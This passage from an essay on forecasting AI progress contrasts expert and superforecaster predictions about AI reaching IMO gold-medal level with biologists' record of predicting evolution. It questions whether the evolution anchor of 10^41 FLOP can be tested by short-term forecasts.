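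An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems achieved that score in July 2025. The organisers had recruited experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but not on evolution.

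None of this evidence covers evolutionary biologists as a group, so there is no basis for saying they forecast AI better or worse than anyone else. The results suggest that knowledge of AI helps with predictions a year or two ahead, and a biologist without that knowledge has no obvious advantage over the public. But these forecasts don't test the anchor, because someone can predict next year's mathematics scores accurately and still be wrong about whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough to repeat animal evolution.

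Biologists have a record of predicting evolution, mostly over short periods. Waddington told the Wistar meeting that if people used a new insecticide on flies in Madagascar, the flies would evolve resistance within a few generations. He couldn't say whether they would grow a less permeable skin, make an enzyme that broke down the poison or resist it in some other way. Experts can be wrong about what happened even in a well-studied laboratory population, as Turner, Blount and Lenski were about the extinction in Lenski's flasks. Predictions about insecticide resistance are more reliable than predictions about human-level intelligence because biologists have watched many insect populations evolve resistance but know of only one lineage that evolved that level of intelligence.
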